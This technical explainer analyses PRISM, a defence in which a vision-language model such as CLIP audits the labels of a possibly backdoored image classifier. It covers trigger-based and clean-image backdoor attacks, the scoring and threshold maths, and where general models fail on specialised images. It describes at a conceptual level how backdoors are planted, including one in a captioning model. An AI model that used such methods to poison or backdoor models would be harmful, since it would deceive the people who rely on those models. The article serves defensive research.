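# General vision-language models as independent gatekeepers for image classifiers, and the domain gap that limits them

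## What does an outside vision-language model check, and what is it guarding against?

An image classifier is a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose a classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, including frog and airplane, and gets more than nine in ten right. Someone then pastes a small square of coloured pixels into the corner of a frog photograph, and the classifier labels it an airplane with high confidence, though the frog is still visible. A second model, which other people trained on other pictures, can score how well the image fits a written description. It scores "a photo of an airplane" well below "a photo of a frog", so a simple rule can reject the airplane label before anyone acts on it.

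The classifier in this example has a backdoor, a hidden rule learned in training that forces one label (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears. The second model is a vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images and text together and can score how well a picture fits a description. A VLM that checks another model's labels is an auditor, the model it checks is the protected classifier (many papers say "victim model"), and the rule that accepts or refuses the label is the gate. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PRISM, in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*. The frog example follows their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with airplane as the target class. By their own measurements, PRISM reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks in those tests to below 1%.

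### How a backdoor gets in

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. On signs without a sticker, its accuracy fell by less than 1%. A customer who measured accuracy on held-back images would therefore miss the backdoor, because none of those images contains the sticker that triggers it. In the attacks Gu and colleagues described, the user either pays someone else to train the model or downloads a finished model and adapts it to a new task. Adapting the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When they retrained the American classifier on Swedish signs, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

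The attacker usually alters a small share of the training images or labels so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists changing a model's parameters directly as a possible method.

The eleven attacks in the PRISM tests differ in what the trigger looks like and in what a person inspecting the training data would notice. BadNets has the plainest trigger, a visible patch, which *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes as the same block of pixels in the same position in every image. A blended attack lays a second picture, such as one of Hello Kitty, faintly over the whole of the first. Input-dependent attacks, such as the one in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), vary the trigger from image to image, so a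 defender has no single recurring pattern to look for. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images keep labels that look correct to a human inspector. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) proposed this because the wrong labels in earlier attacks were easy to spot. Clean-image attacks change only the training labels.

In a clean-image attack, nobody adds a trigger to the training images, because the trigger can be something that some photographs already contain. The five researchers who built PRISM had earlier designed such an attack. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for naturally occurring image features that could serve as triggers, and the backdoored models lost less than 1% of their accuracy on clean images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that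 the attacker may not need to alter the picture when attacking, if an unaltered one happens to set off the backdoor.

In all five families, the triggered image still shows its original subject. The outside check relies on this: the auditor measures whether the label fits the image, without searching for patches, overlays or any other property of the trigger. The gate therefore also catches ordinary classifier errors. In Xu and colleagues' plots of the auditor's support for each label, most of the clean images that the classifier got wrong fall in the same low region as the triggered ones. So a refusal is evidence that a label is wrong, and only indirectly evidence of an attack. The check is less suited to cases where an attacker alters an image until it really does resemble the target class, because the forced label is then no longer clearly wrong. Xu and colleagues place such cases outside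 the definition of a backdoor attack.

### Measuring accuracy and attack success

Two rates describe how well a defended or undefended system does. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free images that get the right label. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images, taken from classes other than the target, that get the target label:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\hat{y}(x) = y\big]$$

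$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{P}\,\mid\, y \neq y_t}\big[\hat{y}(\mathcal{T}(x)) = y_t\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its true label, $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of clean images, $\mathcal{T}$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $y_t$ is the target class. The output label is $\hat{y}$, which in a system with a gate is the final label after the gate has acted. The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes real airplanes, since labelling an airplane "airplane" is not a success for the attacker.

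With the visible patch and no defence, Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy (CA) of 92.3% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.9%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a clean accuracy of 93.65% for a normally trained classifier of the same architecture. A buyer would be unlikely to suspect sabotage from a difference of 1.35 percentage points.

Neither rate is very informative alone. A system that replaced every airplane label with another class would have an ASR of zero but get every real airplane wrong. ASR also doesn't measure whether a frog that avoids the airplane label is then correctly labeled as a frog. Wu and colleagues therefore add a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that get their original, correct label. Robust accuracy matters for PRISM because PRISM replaces a refused label with the VLM's own best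 answer, which may be a different wrong label.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

The default auditor in PRISM is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. If the two embeddings are treated as arrows, their cosine similarity is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

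Training requires no list of classes. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and fed them to the encoders in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows just over a billion image-text combinations, of which 32,768 are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower the similarity of all the others. This produces a shared space in which photographs of frogs lie close to sentences about frogs.

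Nothing more is necessary for zero-shot classification, which means choosing among class names without any training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding, the text anchor $t_k$ of class $k$. For a new image with embedding $z$, the model computes the cosine similarity to every anchor, multiplies by a scale $s$ that it learned in training, and converts the results into probabilities:

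$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big(s\,\cos(z, t_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s\,\cos(z, t_j)\big)}$$

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. The best CLIP model correctly labelled 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Single-word captions are also rare on the internet, so a class name alone is an unusual input for the text encoder. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%.

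An auditor uses the same similarities for a narrower purpose, to check how well "airplane" matches the picture compared with the other names on the list. It does not have to identify what the picture shows.

### What the defender has to work with

PRISM is meant for a defender who runs a classifier they have reason to doubt, but who has no training data or labelled images. The defender does have a public VLM, which Xu and colleagues assume to be clean. The system must respond to unlabelled images as they arrive, and the weights of both the classifier and the VLM stay fixed.

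The defender also needs the class names in words, a requirement that their threat model does not state explicitly. Radford and colleagues found that the released versions of some datasets, including a well-known one of German traffic signs, seemed to give only numbers for the classes, which rules out zero-shot classification until someone supplies the names. For digit datasets, Xu and colleagues rewrite the label "1" as "the digit one". A factory classifier whose classes are internal part numbers would give a text encoder very little useful information.

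These restrictions exclude most of the older defences. Some clean the training set before training and others change the training procedure, so both need the training data. Wu and colleagues note that many methods that work on a finished model require a small set of clean images. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) sorts detection methods by whether they check a dataset, a model or a single input. An outside auditor checks single inputs. It doesn't determine whether the classifier has a backdoor, and any backdoor remains in the classifier while it is in use.

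### Defences that rely on the suspect model

Two other approaches work under similar restrictions, and both get their evidence from the protected classifier. Xu and colleagues call them "internal diagnosis."

The first approach repairs the model. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) removes neurons with unusual sensitivity and needs no data. It assumes that a backdoor leaves a visible statistical trace in the network. Xu and colleagues argue that advanced input-dependent attacks defeat such methods because the attackers remove the trace during training. Their own results support this only in part. On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the success rate of three of the four input-dependent attacks to below 5%, but the much older blended attack still succeeded 76.3% of the time and one clean-label attack 93.5% of the time.

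The second approach changes the image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. *SCALE-UP* (2023) does this by scaling the image, and it needs only the classifier's predicted labels, not its weights. The method assumes that a trigger responds to such changes differently from the ordinary content of a picture. A natural feature used as a trigger should break that assumption because it is ordinary content, and SCALE-UP did fail every time against the clean-image attack by the PRISM researchers. However, it held ASR to 0.1% against the other clean-image attack, while the blended attack got past it in 97.5% of cases. The assumptions of both approaches do fail, but the family of an attack does not reliably predict when. For a defender who does not know which attack to expect, this is arguably worse than a predictable weakness.

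Some methods of the second kind also use an outside model. ZIP, for example, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove possible triggers from the picture. But the protected classifier still labels the cleaned picture, so the method works only if the triggers are gone. With an outside auditor, the evidence against a label comes from a model that took no part in producing it. Wu and colleagues list an earlier method that also compares images with words, looking for mismatches between pictures and labels in a training set before training begins. PRISM makes a similar comparison after deployment, when the training set is unavailable.

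### What the outside check assumes

The auditor must not share the protected classifier's backdoor. Xu and colleagues argue that a VLM trained on a vast, general image collection is statistically independent of the data that poisoned the classifier. The plain-language summary of *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* on the ICML 2026 conference site compares the VLM to an independent witness. Direct evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues gave the triggered images to CLIP alone and it chose the target label at most 0.7% of the time under any of the eleven attacks.

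That result shows that the ordinary triggers do not carry over to CLIP, but it does not establish PRISM's assumption that a public VLM is clean. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes models of this type as highly vulnerable to backdoor attacks, and reports a feature in OpenAI's official CLIP that behaves like a backdoor, though nobody planted it on purpose. The check can still work when the auditor has some flaws of this kind. In the PRISM tests, it failed only when the auditor responded to the same trigger with the same target class as the classifier.

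The auditor must also be able to detect a wrong label, which requires less knowledge of the images than naming the right one. Xu and colleagues give the example of an attack that mixes the features of two classes. The VLM may be uncertain whether the image shows a cat or a dog, but it still finds nothing to support "airplane". The knowledge required therefore depends on how different the target class is from the true one. Rejecting "airplane" for a frog takes little expertise, but in the traffic-sign tests, where the target class was the 20 km/h speed limit, the auditor must tell the numbers apart to reject that label for a 50 km/h sign.

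Replacing the suspect classifier with the VLM would lower accuracy from about 92% to 86.7% even on CIFAR-10, and Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak on satellite images, tumour detection in lymph nodes and German traffic signs. A VLM trained for the specialised field would have more relevant knowledge, but Xu and colleagues warn that such models typically come from third parties and may themselves be untrustworthy. A defender who uses one may therefore have less confidence in its independence.

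## How does the gate score an image and decide whether to reject a label?

While the protected classifier labels an image, the auditor's image encoder turns the same picture into an embedding $z$, and PRISM measures how close $z$ lies to two prototypes of every class: the text anchor $t_k$, and a visual prototype $c_k$, the average embedding of earlier images that the gate accepted as class $k$. The auditor's score for class $k$ is a weighted average of the two similarities:

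$$S_k = \lambda \cos(z, c_k) + (1-\lambda)\cos(z, t_k)$$

The default weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, so words and pictures count equally. (In their appendix, Xu and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the text anchors instead, which makes no difference at 0.5.)

The gate then takes the auditor's score for the label that the classifier chose, written $\hat{y}_S$, and subtracts the highest score of any other class. The result is the margin:

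$$m = S_{\hat{y}_S} - \max_{i \neq \hat{y}_S} S_i$$

The margin is positive if the auditor also scores the classifier's label highest, and negative if it scores another class higher. The gate converts the margin into $\Delta$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau_k$. If $\Delta$ exceeds $\tau_k$, the system keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, it outputs the class with the highest auditor score.

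The formula uses the classifier's label but not its confidence, so the very confident prediction that a trigger usually produces gets no extra weight. Xu and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' scores. On CIFAR-10 this gave a clean accuracy of 94.7%, better than PRISM's 93.2%, but the attacks still succeeded 75.7% of the time on average because the classifier's confident wrong predictions outweighed the auditor's scores.

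### How the margin differs from maximum concept matching

Comparing an image with text anchors and refusing poor matches is an older idea. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, used it for out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting images that belong to none of the classes on the list. Their score, maximum concept matching, is the highest probability that CLIP assigns to any class:

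$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and text anchor $i$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $T$ is a temperature, which is 1 in most of their experiments. They set the threshold so that a large share (such as 95%) of images from the listed classes score above it. An image that scores below the threshold is treated as belonging to none of the listed classes.

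The division by the sum does more work than it seems to. CLIP's cosines sit in a narrow band. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimated that a cutoff on the highest cosine would have to lie at about 0.26, while the second-best class for a foreign image scored about 0.23. At $T = 1$, differences this small leave every class with a probability close to $1/K$, and the score is approximately

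$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\big(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over all classes. So the score measures how far the best match stands above the average match. In the same test, with nature photographs as the foreign images, this relative score cut the share that slipped through by 22.6 percentage points compared with the highest cosine alone. PRISM's margin is a relative score too, and presumably benefits for the same reason.

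But the two scores measure different things. Maximum concept matching doesn't use another model's label. A picture of a frog with a coloured square in the corner would pass easily even if the classifier labelled it "airplane", because "frog" is on the list. PRISM uses the classifier's label where Ming and colleagues use the best match, so its score depends on how well that label fits the image.

PRISM has the opposite weakness. Given a photograph of a tree and a list of animals, the classifier and the auditor may both choose "bird", which makes the margin positive. A defender worried about foreign images as well as triggers could run both checks on the same similarities with almost no extra computation.

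Two of their other findings also apply to the margin. Averaging the text embeddings of five phrasings, such as "A blurry photo of a" and "A photo of many", reduced the share of foreign images that went undetected on ImageNet from 38.17% to 35.23%. This adds no computation per image, because the averages can be computed in advance. Xu and colleagues list one template for each dataset, so averaging several may bring a small improvement.

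Longer class lists also made detection harder. With a smaller CLIP model, Ming and colleagues found that 0.33% of foreign images went undetected when the list held ten ImageNet classes, 32.58% when it held 100 and 42.74% when it held all 1,000. Longer lists should also make the margin less reliable, since the best rival is the highest-scoring other name, and a longer list is more likely to contain a close one.

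### What the exponential does

PRISM does not threshold the margin directly. It uses

$$\Delta = \exp(m)$$

In a made-up example that ignores the visual prototypes, a picture of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to "cat", 0.19 to "airplane" and less to every other class. A backdoored classifier labels it "airplane", so the margin $m$ is $0.19 - 0.28 = -0.09$ and $\Delta = e^{-0.09} \approx 0.91$. If the classifier had answered "cat", the margin would be $+0.09$ and $\Delta$ about 1.09. For margins this small, $e^m$ is almost exactly $1 + m$, so a threshold on $\Delta$ works nearly the same way as a threshold on the margin.

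If the system first multiplies the similarities by 100, the margins become $-9$ and $+9$, and $\Delta$ becomes about 0.0001 for "airplane" and about 8,100 for "cat". Released CLIP models apply roughly this scale in zero-shot classification.

For CLIP and similar models, the appendix by Xu and colleagues describes both sets of scores as cosine similarities between −1 and 1, which means PRISM does not multiply them by a scale factor. Their reason for using the exponential does not fit this range well. They want it to limit the effect of differences that can approach minus infinity, and they read a $\Delta$ near zero as strong disagreement. But a difference of two cosines cannot fall below −2, so $\Delta$ cannot fall below about 0.14, and in practice it will stay close to 1. The README of the public code, binyxu's *PRISM*, describes three settings (the threshold coefficient, the type of VLM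 and the weight between text and visual prototypes) but no similarity scale, so it does not settle which scale PRISM uses.

The raw-cosine reading is more believable, because the threshold would barely work otherwise. Suppose the gate has accepted five earlier airplane labels with margins of −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. On raw cosines, their $\Delta$ values have a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of 0.028, so a threshold two standard deviations below the mean is about 0.97. The cat labelled "airplane" falls below this threshold at 0.91, while the weakest of the five real airplanes stays above it at 0.98, even though another class scored slightly higher than "airplane" for that image.

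Multiplying by 100 gives the same five images $\Delta$ values from 0.14 to 403, with a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 155. The threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, is now about −213. Since $\Delta$ is never negative, the gate would accept every airplane label, including the one on the cat image.

### A separate threshold for each class

A single cutoff for all labels would be crude. Correct cat labels probably have small margins, because "dog" is always a close rival, while a class with no near neighbours on the list will have large ones. PRISM therefore keeps running statistics of $\Delta$ for each class $k$, presumably the class that the classifier chose, and sets

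$$\tau_k = \mu_k + \tilde{\zeta}_k\,\sigma_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation. Without any correction, the coefficient $\tilde{\zeta}_k$ equals a fixed setting $\zeta$, which is −2 by default. The gate then rejects a label when its $\Delta$ lies more than two standard deviations below what is usual for that class.

If $\Delta$ followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of correct labels would fall below that threshold and be rejected. Because the gate rejects on one side only, the setting would cover about 97.7% of the distribution, not the 95% or so that Xu and colleagues give at one point, which is the share within two standard deviations on both sides. The measured rejection rate for correct labels was higher, averaging 5.8% on CIFAR-10.

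The distribution of $\Delta$ is not normal, though, and its asymmetry varies from dataset to dataset. Statisticians measure asymmetry by skewness, here $\gamma$. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive when the long tail points towards high values and negative when it points towards low ones. PRISM adjusts the coefficient with the Cornish-Fisher expansion, a formula from 1937 that estimates the quantiles of a non-normal distribution from its moments. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. With the skewness term alone, the formula is

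$$\tilde{\zeta} = \zeta + \frac{\gamma}{6}\left(\zeta^2 - 1\right)$$

At $\zeta = -2$ this reduces to $\tilde{\zeta} = -2 + \gamma/2$, and so:

| Skewness $\gamma$ | Coefficient $\tilde{\zeta}$ | Where the threshold lies |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.5 | 2.5 standard deviations below the mean |
| 0 | −2 | 2 standard deviations below the mean |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 standard deviations below the mean |
| 4 | 0 | at the mean |

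Positive skewness permits a higher threshold because the lower tail is short. The exponential distribution with mean 1 is an extreme case, with a standard deviation of 1, a skewness of 2, and no values below zero. An uncorrected threshold of $1 - 2 = -1$ would therefore never reject anything. The corrected coefficient is −1, which raises the threshold to 0, very close to the target of 0.02, the value with 2.3% of the distribution below it.

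The gate accepts a label only if $\Delta$ exceeds $\tau$, so raising $\tau$ can only increase rejections, of clean and triggered images alike. Xu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that positive skewness raises the threshold "to reduce false rejections". The better justification is that when skewness is positive, few clean images lie far below the mean, so a higher threshold can catch more attacks without exceeding the target false rejection rate. They are right about negative skewness, where the lower tail is long and a lower threshold avoids rejecting the clean images in it.

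### Where the correction breaks down

The expansion is an approximation, and it has a limit that is easy to derive. A sensible quantile formula must be monotone: asking for a smaller share of rejections should always lower the threshold. Write the coefficient as a function of the setting,

$$w(\zeta) = \zeta + \frac{\gamma}{6}(\zeta^2 - 1), \qquad w'(\zeta) = 1 + \frac{\gamma\zeta}{3}$$

At $\zeta = -2$, the slope of the threshold with respect to $\zeta$ is $1 - 2\gamma/3$, which is positive only when the skewness $\gamma$ is below 1.5. Above 1.5, lowering $\zeta$ from −2 raises the threshold. With a skewness of 4, for example, the default $\zeta$ of −2 puts the threshold at the mean. A defender who found that too strict might lower $\zeta$ to −3, but the threshold would rise to 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the gate would reject nearly everything.

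Past a skewness of 1.5, the guarantee about direction no longer holds, and the size of the error depends on the particular distribution. The error can still be small. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and the formula still gave nearly the right answer for it.

PRISM does limit $\gamma$, but only to the range from −10 to 10. At $\gamma = 10$ the coefficient is +3, so the threshold lies three standard deviations above the mean. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, at most 10% of any distribution's values are that high, so the gate would reject at least 90% of correct labels for the class.

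Xu and colleagues introduced the clamp to counter the volatility of small samples, but small samples cannot reach it. Under the formula PRISM uses, the largest skewness that $n$ values can have is $(n-2)/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 9.85 for $n = 100$. A clamp at 1.5 would keep the control working in the right direction at the default setting, but it would also remove part of the correction in cases like the exponential one, where the correction is right.

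PRISM protects the early period better with a separate rule, which multiplies the skewness term by the number of images seen divided by about 100, until that fraction reaches 1. The first thresholds therefore depend almost entirely on the mean and standard deviation. Even at 100 images, a sample from a normal distribution typically shows a skewness of about 0.24 in either direction by chance, which shifts the coefficient by a tolerable 0.12. With ten images the typical error would be several times larger, but this rule removes most of its effect.

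It's hard to say how often real image streams reach the dangerous region. The histograms by Xu and colleagues show lopsided distributions, with a sharp peak and heavy tails on the handwritten digits of MNIST and a broader spread on ImageNet. They overlay each histogram with a curve calculated from the running mean, standard deviation and skewness, and describe the fit as tight. That is mildly reassuring. The curve's formula gives a negative density two standard deviations below the mean once the skewness $\gamma$ exceeds 3, so a curve that follows the data closely in its lower tail probably comes from a moderate skewness.

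### Does the skewness correction help?

Xu and colleagues tested different values of $\zeta$ on two VLMs and four datasets. With the correction, −2 worked best in every case. Without it, −2 worked best for CIFAR but −3 worked best for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

If the corrected coefficient is right, the GTSRB figure gives $-2 + \gamma/2 = -3$, so the skewness of $\Delta$ is roughly −2, though this estimate rests on a single best setting. That skewness implies a long lower tail, and the formula moves the threshold in the right direction for such a tail. The figure also supports the reading that $\Delta$ is computed from raw cosines. A threshold at $\mu - 3\sigma$ can reject a positive quantity only if $\sigma$ is less than a third of $\mu$. If the cosines were multiplied by 100, the clean margins of a class could vary by only about 0.003 in cosine, which is not believable for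 photographs of traffic signs in all weathers.

They also ran an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The figures are averages over eleven attacks, with each version at its own best settings:

| Dataset | Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | with skewness correction | 71.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | without | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| GTSRB | with skewness correction | 92.3% | 3.4% |
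| GTSRB | without | 91.6% | 2.8% |

On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, removing the skewness correction let slightly fewer attacks through on average but lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. Most of that drop came from WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, where accuracy was 80.8% without the correction and 87.0% with it. Under one clean-label attack, the attack success rate was 6.7% without the correction and 9.9% with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that all three components they removed in turn are essential, but the GTSRB averages show large losses only for the other two, online updating and visual prototypes.

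A better argument for the correction than the one PRISM gives is that it may spare the defender from having to tune $\zeta$. Tuning requires labelled clean images and known attacks, and the defender in PRISM's threat model has neither. The correction would remove this need if −2 works everywhere with it, while the best value without it varies between −2 and −3. The ablation cannot show this benefit because it compares each version at its best setting. A test with $\zeta$ fixed at −2 for both versions, on datasets not used to choose that value, would measure it directly.

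### What happens after a rejection

Xu and colleagues write in their plain-language summary for ICML that PRISM blocks the suspicious prediction before it reaches the user. The algorithm then gives the user the auditor's label instead, so it uses the same scores to test the classifier's label and to choose its replacement.

A rejection changes the output only when $\Delta$ is below 1, because when $\Delta$ is above 1 the classifier's label already has the highest auditor score and would be replaced with itself. So if the threshold for a class is 1 or higher, PRISM returns the auditor's highest-scoring label for every image that the classifier assigns to that class.

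So the classifier adds something only when the threshold is below 1. In the invented airplane example, the threshold was about 0.97, and the gate accepted an airplane label at 0.98 although another class scored higher. The gap between $\tau$ and 1 is the amount by which the auditor may disagree before PRISM overrules the classifier. A skewness estimate that pushes the threshold up to the mean can eliminate this gap, leaving the auditor alone to decide whether to accept labels for that class. The loss would be moderate on CIFAR-10, where CLIP alone does fairly well. It could be severe on GTSRB, where CLIP alone scores 25.1% and the unprotected classifiers averaged 98.0%, unless the visual prototypes had already made the auditor much better than its text anchors.

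The fallback can also help when there is no attack. On STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, the classifier Xu and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 64.8%, against 97.1% for CLIP, and PRISM raised clean accuracy by 26 to 33 points depending on the attack. These gains come from a good auditor correcting a poor classifier. They are little evidence of security, and someone with such an auditor might not need the classifier.

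When a wrong label could have serious consequences, a defender might prefer to send rejected images to a person. This would change only the last step and leave the margin and threshold as they are.

### Scoring with a model that writes text

PRISM needs a score for each class to compute a margin. CLIP produces these scores directly, as similarities, but many newer VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, generate text instead. For these models, Xu and colleagues provide the image with the instruction "Classify this image" and measure how probable each class name is as the answer. The image and instruction are the same for every class name, so the system processes them once and reuses the stored intermediate results.

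These models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The log-probability of a name that consists of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, given image $x$ and prompt $q$, is

$$\log p(w_1, \ldots, w_n \mid x, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid x, q, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

The paper is inconsistent about how much of this sum PRISM uses. The main text derives the score from the loss on "each candidate label token", which suggests one token per class, presumably the first. The appendix refers to the log-likelihood of the class name tokens, in the plural.

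The difference matters when labels begin with the same word. For "speed limit 20" and "speed limit 50", a first-token score uses only "speed" and gives both labels the same number. If the classifier mislabels a 50 sign as 20, the text margin is at best zero, $\Delta$ is at best 1, and the text score gives the auditor no evidence against the label. The GTSRB tests, where the target class is the 20 km/h limit, require this distinction. The problem would be worse for digits with names like "the digit one", because every name would start with "the" and all ten scores would be identical.

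Scoring the whole name avoids the ties but tends to favor short names, whatever the image shows, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. A common remedy is to divide the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens.

Xu and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.8%, 6.4% and 0.8% under three attacks on GTSRB, with Qwen2.5-VL as the auditor. The complete system evidently told most speed limits apart. The visual prototypes may explain this, because for generative models PRISM takes them from the vision encoder, before any text is introduced.

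Log-probabilities are also on a different scale from cosines. PRISM rescales the text scores within each batch to run from 0 to 1 before combining them with the prototype similarities. If the range covers the whole batch, an image's margin depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a cat image labelled "airplane" has a log-probability of −2 for "cat" and −8 for "airplane", and the scores in the batch run from −20 to −1. The rescaled text margin for "airplane" is $-6/19$, or about −0.32. If the batch also included an image with a score of −39, the margin would shrink to $-6/38$, or about −0.16, and the wrong label would look more acceptable even though the cat image had not changed.

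The appendix also describes a different procedure for generative models. CLIP first picks the 100 most likely classes, and the generative model then ranks these under the instruction "Please answer with exactly one label from the list above." With 100 classes or fewer, the shortlist is the full list. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attacker's target will often be missing from the shortlist. For example, CLIP is unlikely to rank "airplane" in the top 100 for a photograph of a frog. The margin formula still needs a score for the missing label. The natural choice would be to treat the label as unsupported and reject it, but that rejection would depend only on CLIP, not on the larger model. The instruction also produces a single label rather than a score for each class, so the system must still read probabilities off the candidates to compute $\Delta$.

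None of this affects the default system. Xu and colleagues found that CLIP was sufficient as an auditor, and they consider the extra computation of generative models unnecessary for most uses. With CLIP, PRISM took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

A small additional experiment uses no class list. Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in BLIP, a model that writes captions, and used CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between each caption and its image. There are no rival classes to subtract, so the gate applies a threshold to the similarity itself, with one set of statistics for all images. Clean captions averaged 0.306 with a standard deviation of 0.044, and captions forced by the trigger averaged 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.056. Their setting of 2.6 most plausibly means 2.6 standard deviations below the clean mean, which puts the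 threshold at 0.19, well above the scores of almost all the forced captions. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, and caption quality on the standard CIDEr measure fell from 62.6 to 61.2. The test covers only one attack on one captioning model, and the forced caption had almost nothing to do with the pictures. A forced caption that half fits most photographs would be much harder for the gate to detect.

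## Why do general vision-language models misread specialised images?

A gate depends on the auditor's scores, and for some kinds of image those scores carry almost no information. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and it labelled 95.5% of the digits correctly. CLIP, choosing among the names of the same ten digits, labelled 13.4% correctly, while random guessing would give about 10%.

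This shortfall against a trained classifier is the domain gap. It varies greatly with the kind of image and with the auditor. The percentages below are Xu and colleagues' accuracies on clean images, and neither VLM had any training on the task:

| Dataset | Content | Trained classifier | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | 95.5 | 13.4 | 64.5 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 97.8 | 32.6 | 52.5 |
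| LC25000 | lung and colon tissue | 98.7 | 53.7 | not reported |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 99.5 | 62.7 | 92.1 |
| FER2013 | facial expressions | 63.0 | 41.4 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects | 92.9 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 49.3 | 59.6 | 77.1 |
| Food-101 | dishes | 68.7 | 88.8 | 85.5 |
| Oxford Pets | cat and dog breeds | 26.6 | 87.3 | 8.6 |

Some of these accuracy figures are uncertain. Xu and colleagues report 32.6% for CLIP on traffic signs here but 25.1% elsewhere, and for MNIST they report 62.7% here, 43.6% beside their detection rates, and 40% in the text. Xu and colleagues don't explain the differences, which might come from different class descriptions. A second table of the same datasets also has some misaligned rows. For example, it lists the classifier's accuracy on textures as 99.5%, which is the MNIST figure. The paper also calls 25.1% on traffic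 signs "nearly random", which is too harsh because random guessing among GTSRB's 43 classes would score 2.3%.

Average accuracy across all 17 datasets was nearly the same for the classifiers (61.1%), CLIP (60.4%) and Qwen (62.4%), but several of the classifiers were poor. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites purpose-built models that reach 97.1% on Stanford Cars and 98.6% on Food-101. CLIP would be about 37 points behind those models on cars and 10 behind on food. A defender with a good classifier to protect, which is the case that matters, should expect a wider gap than these averages show.

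Qwen's 8.6% on pets looks like a scoring fault. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, from the same model family, on multiple-choice questions about dog breeds, and it answered 96.7% correctly. Choosing among a few options is easier than choosing among 37 breeds, but that can hardly explain an 88-point difference. PRISM instructs the model to classify the image, so it may naturally answer "dog" for a photograph of a beagle rather than name the breed.

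### Concepts that few captions mention

CLIP learns what a phrase looks like from captioned pictures on the internet, so it learns little about things that people seldom photograph and caption. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) measured how performance depends on the number of times $f$ that a concept appears in the training data. Across 16 plots covering different models and tasks, the relation was log-linear:

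$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore raises accuracy by the same amount, $b$. If $b$ were 10 percentage points (an invented value), going from 30% to 60% accuracy would take a thousand times as many examples. The relation held after controlling for the similarity between test and training images, and also in a training set made entirely of synthetic data.

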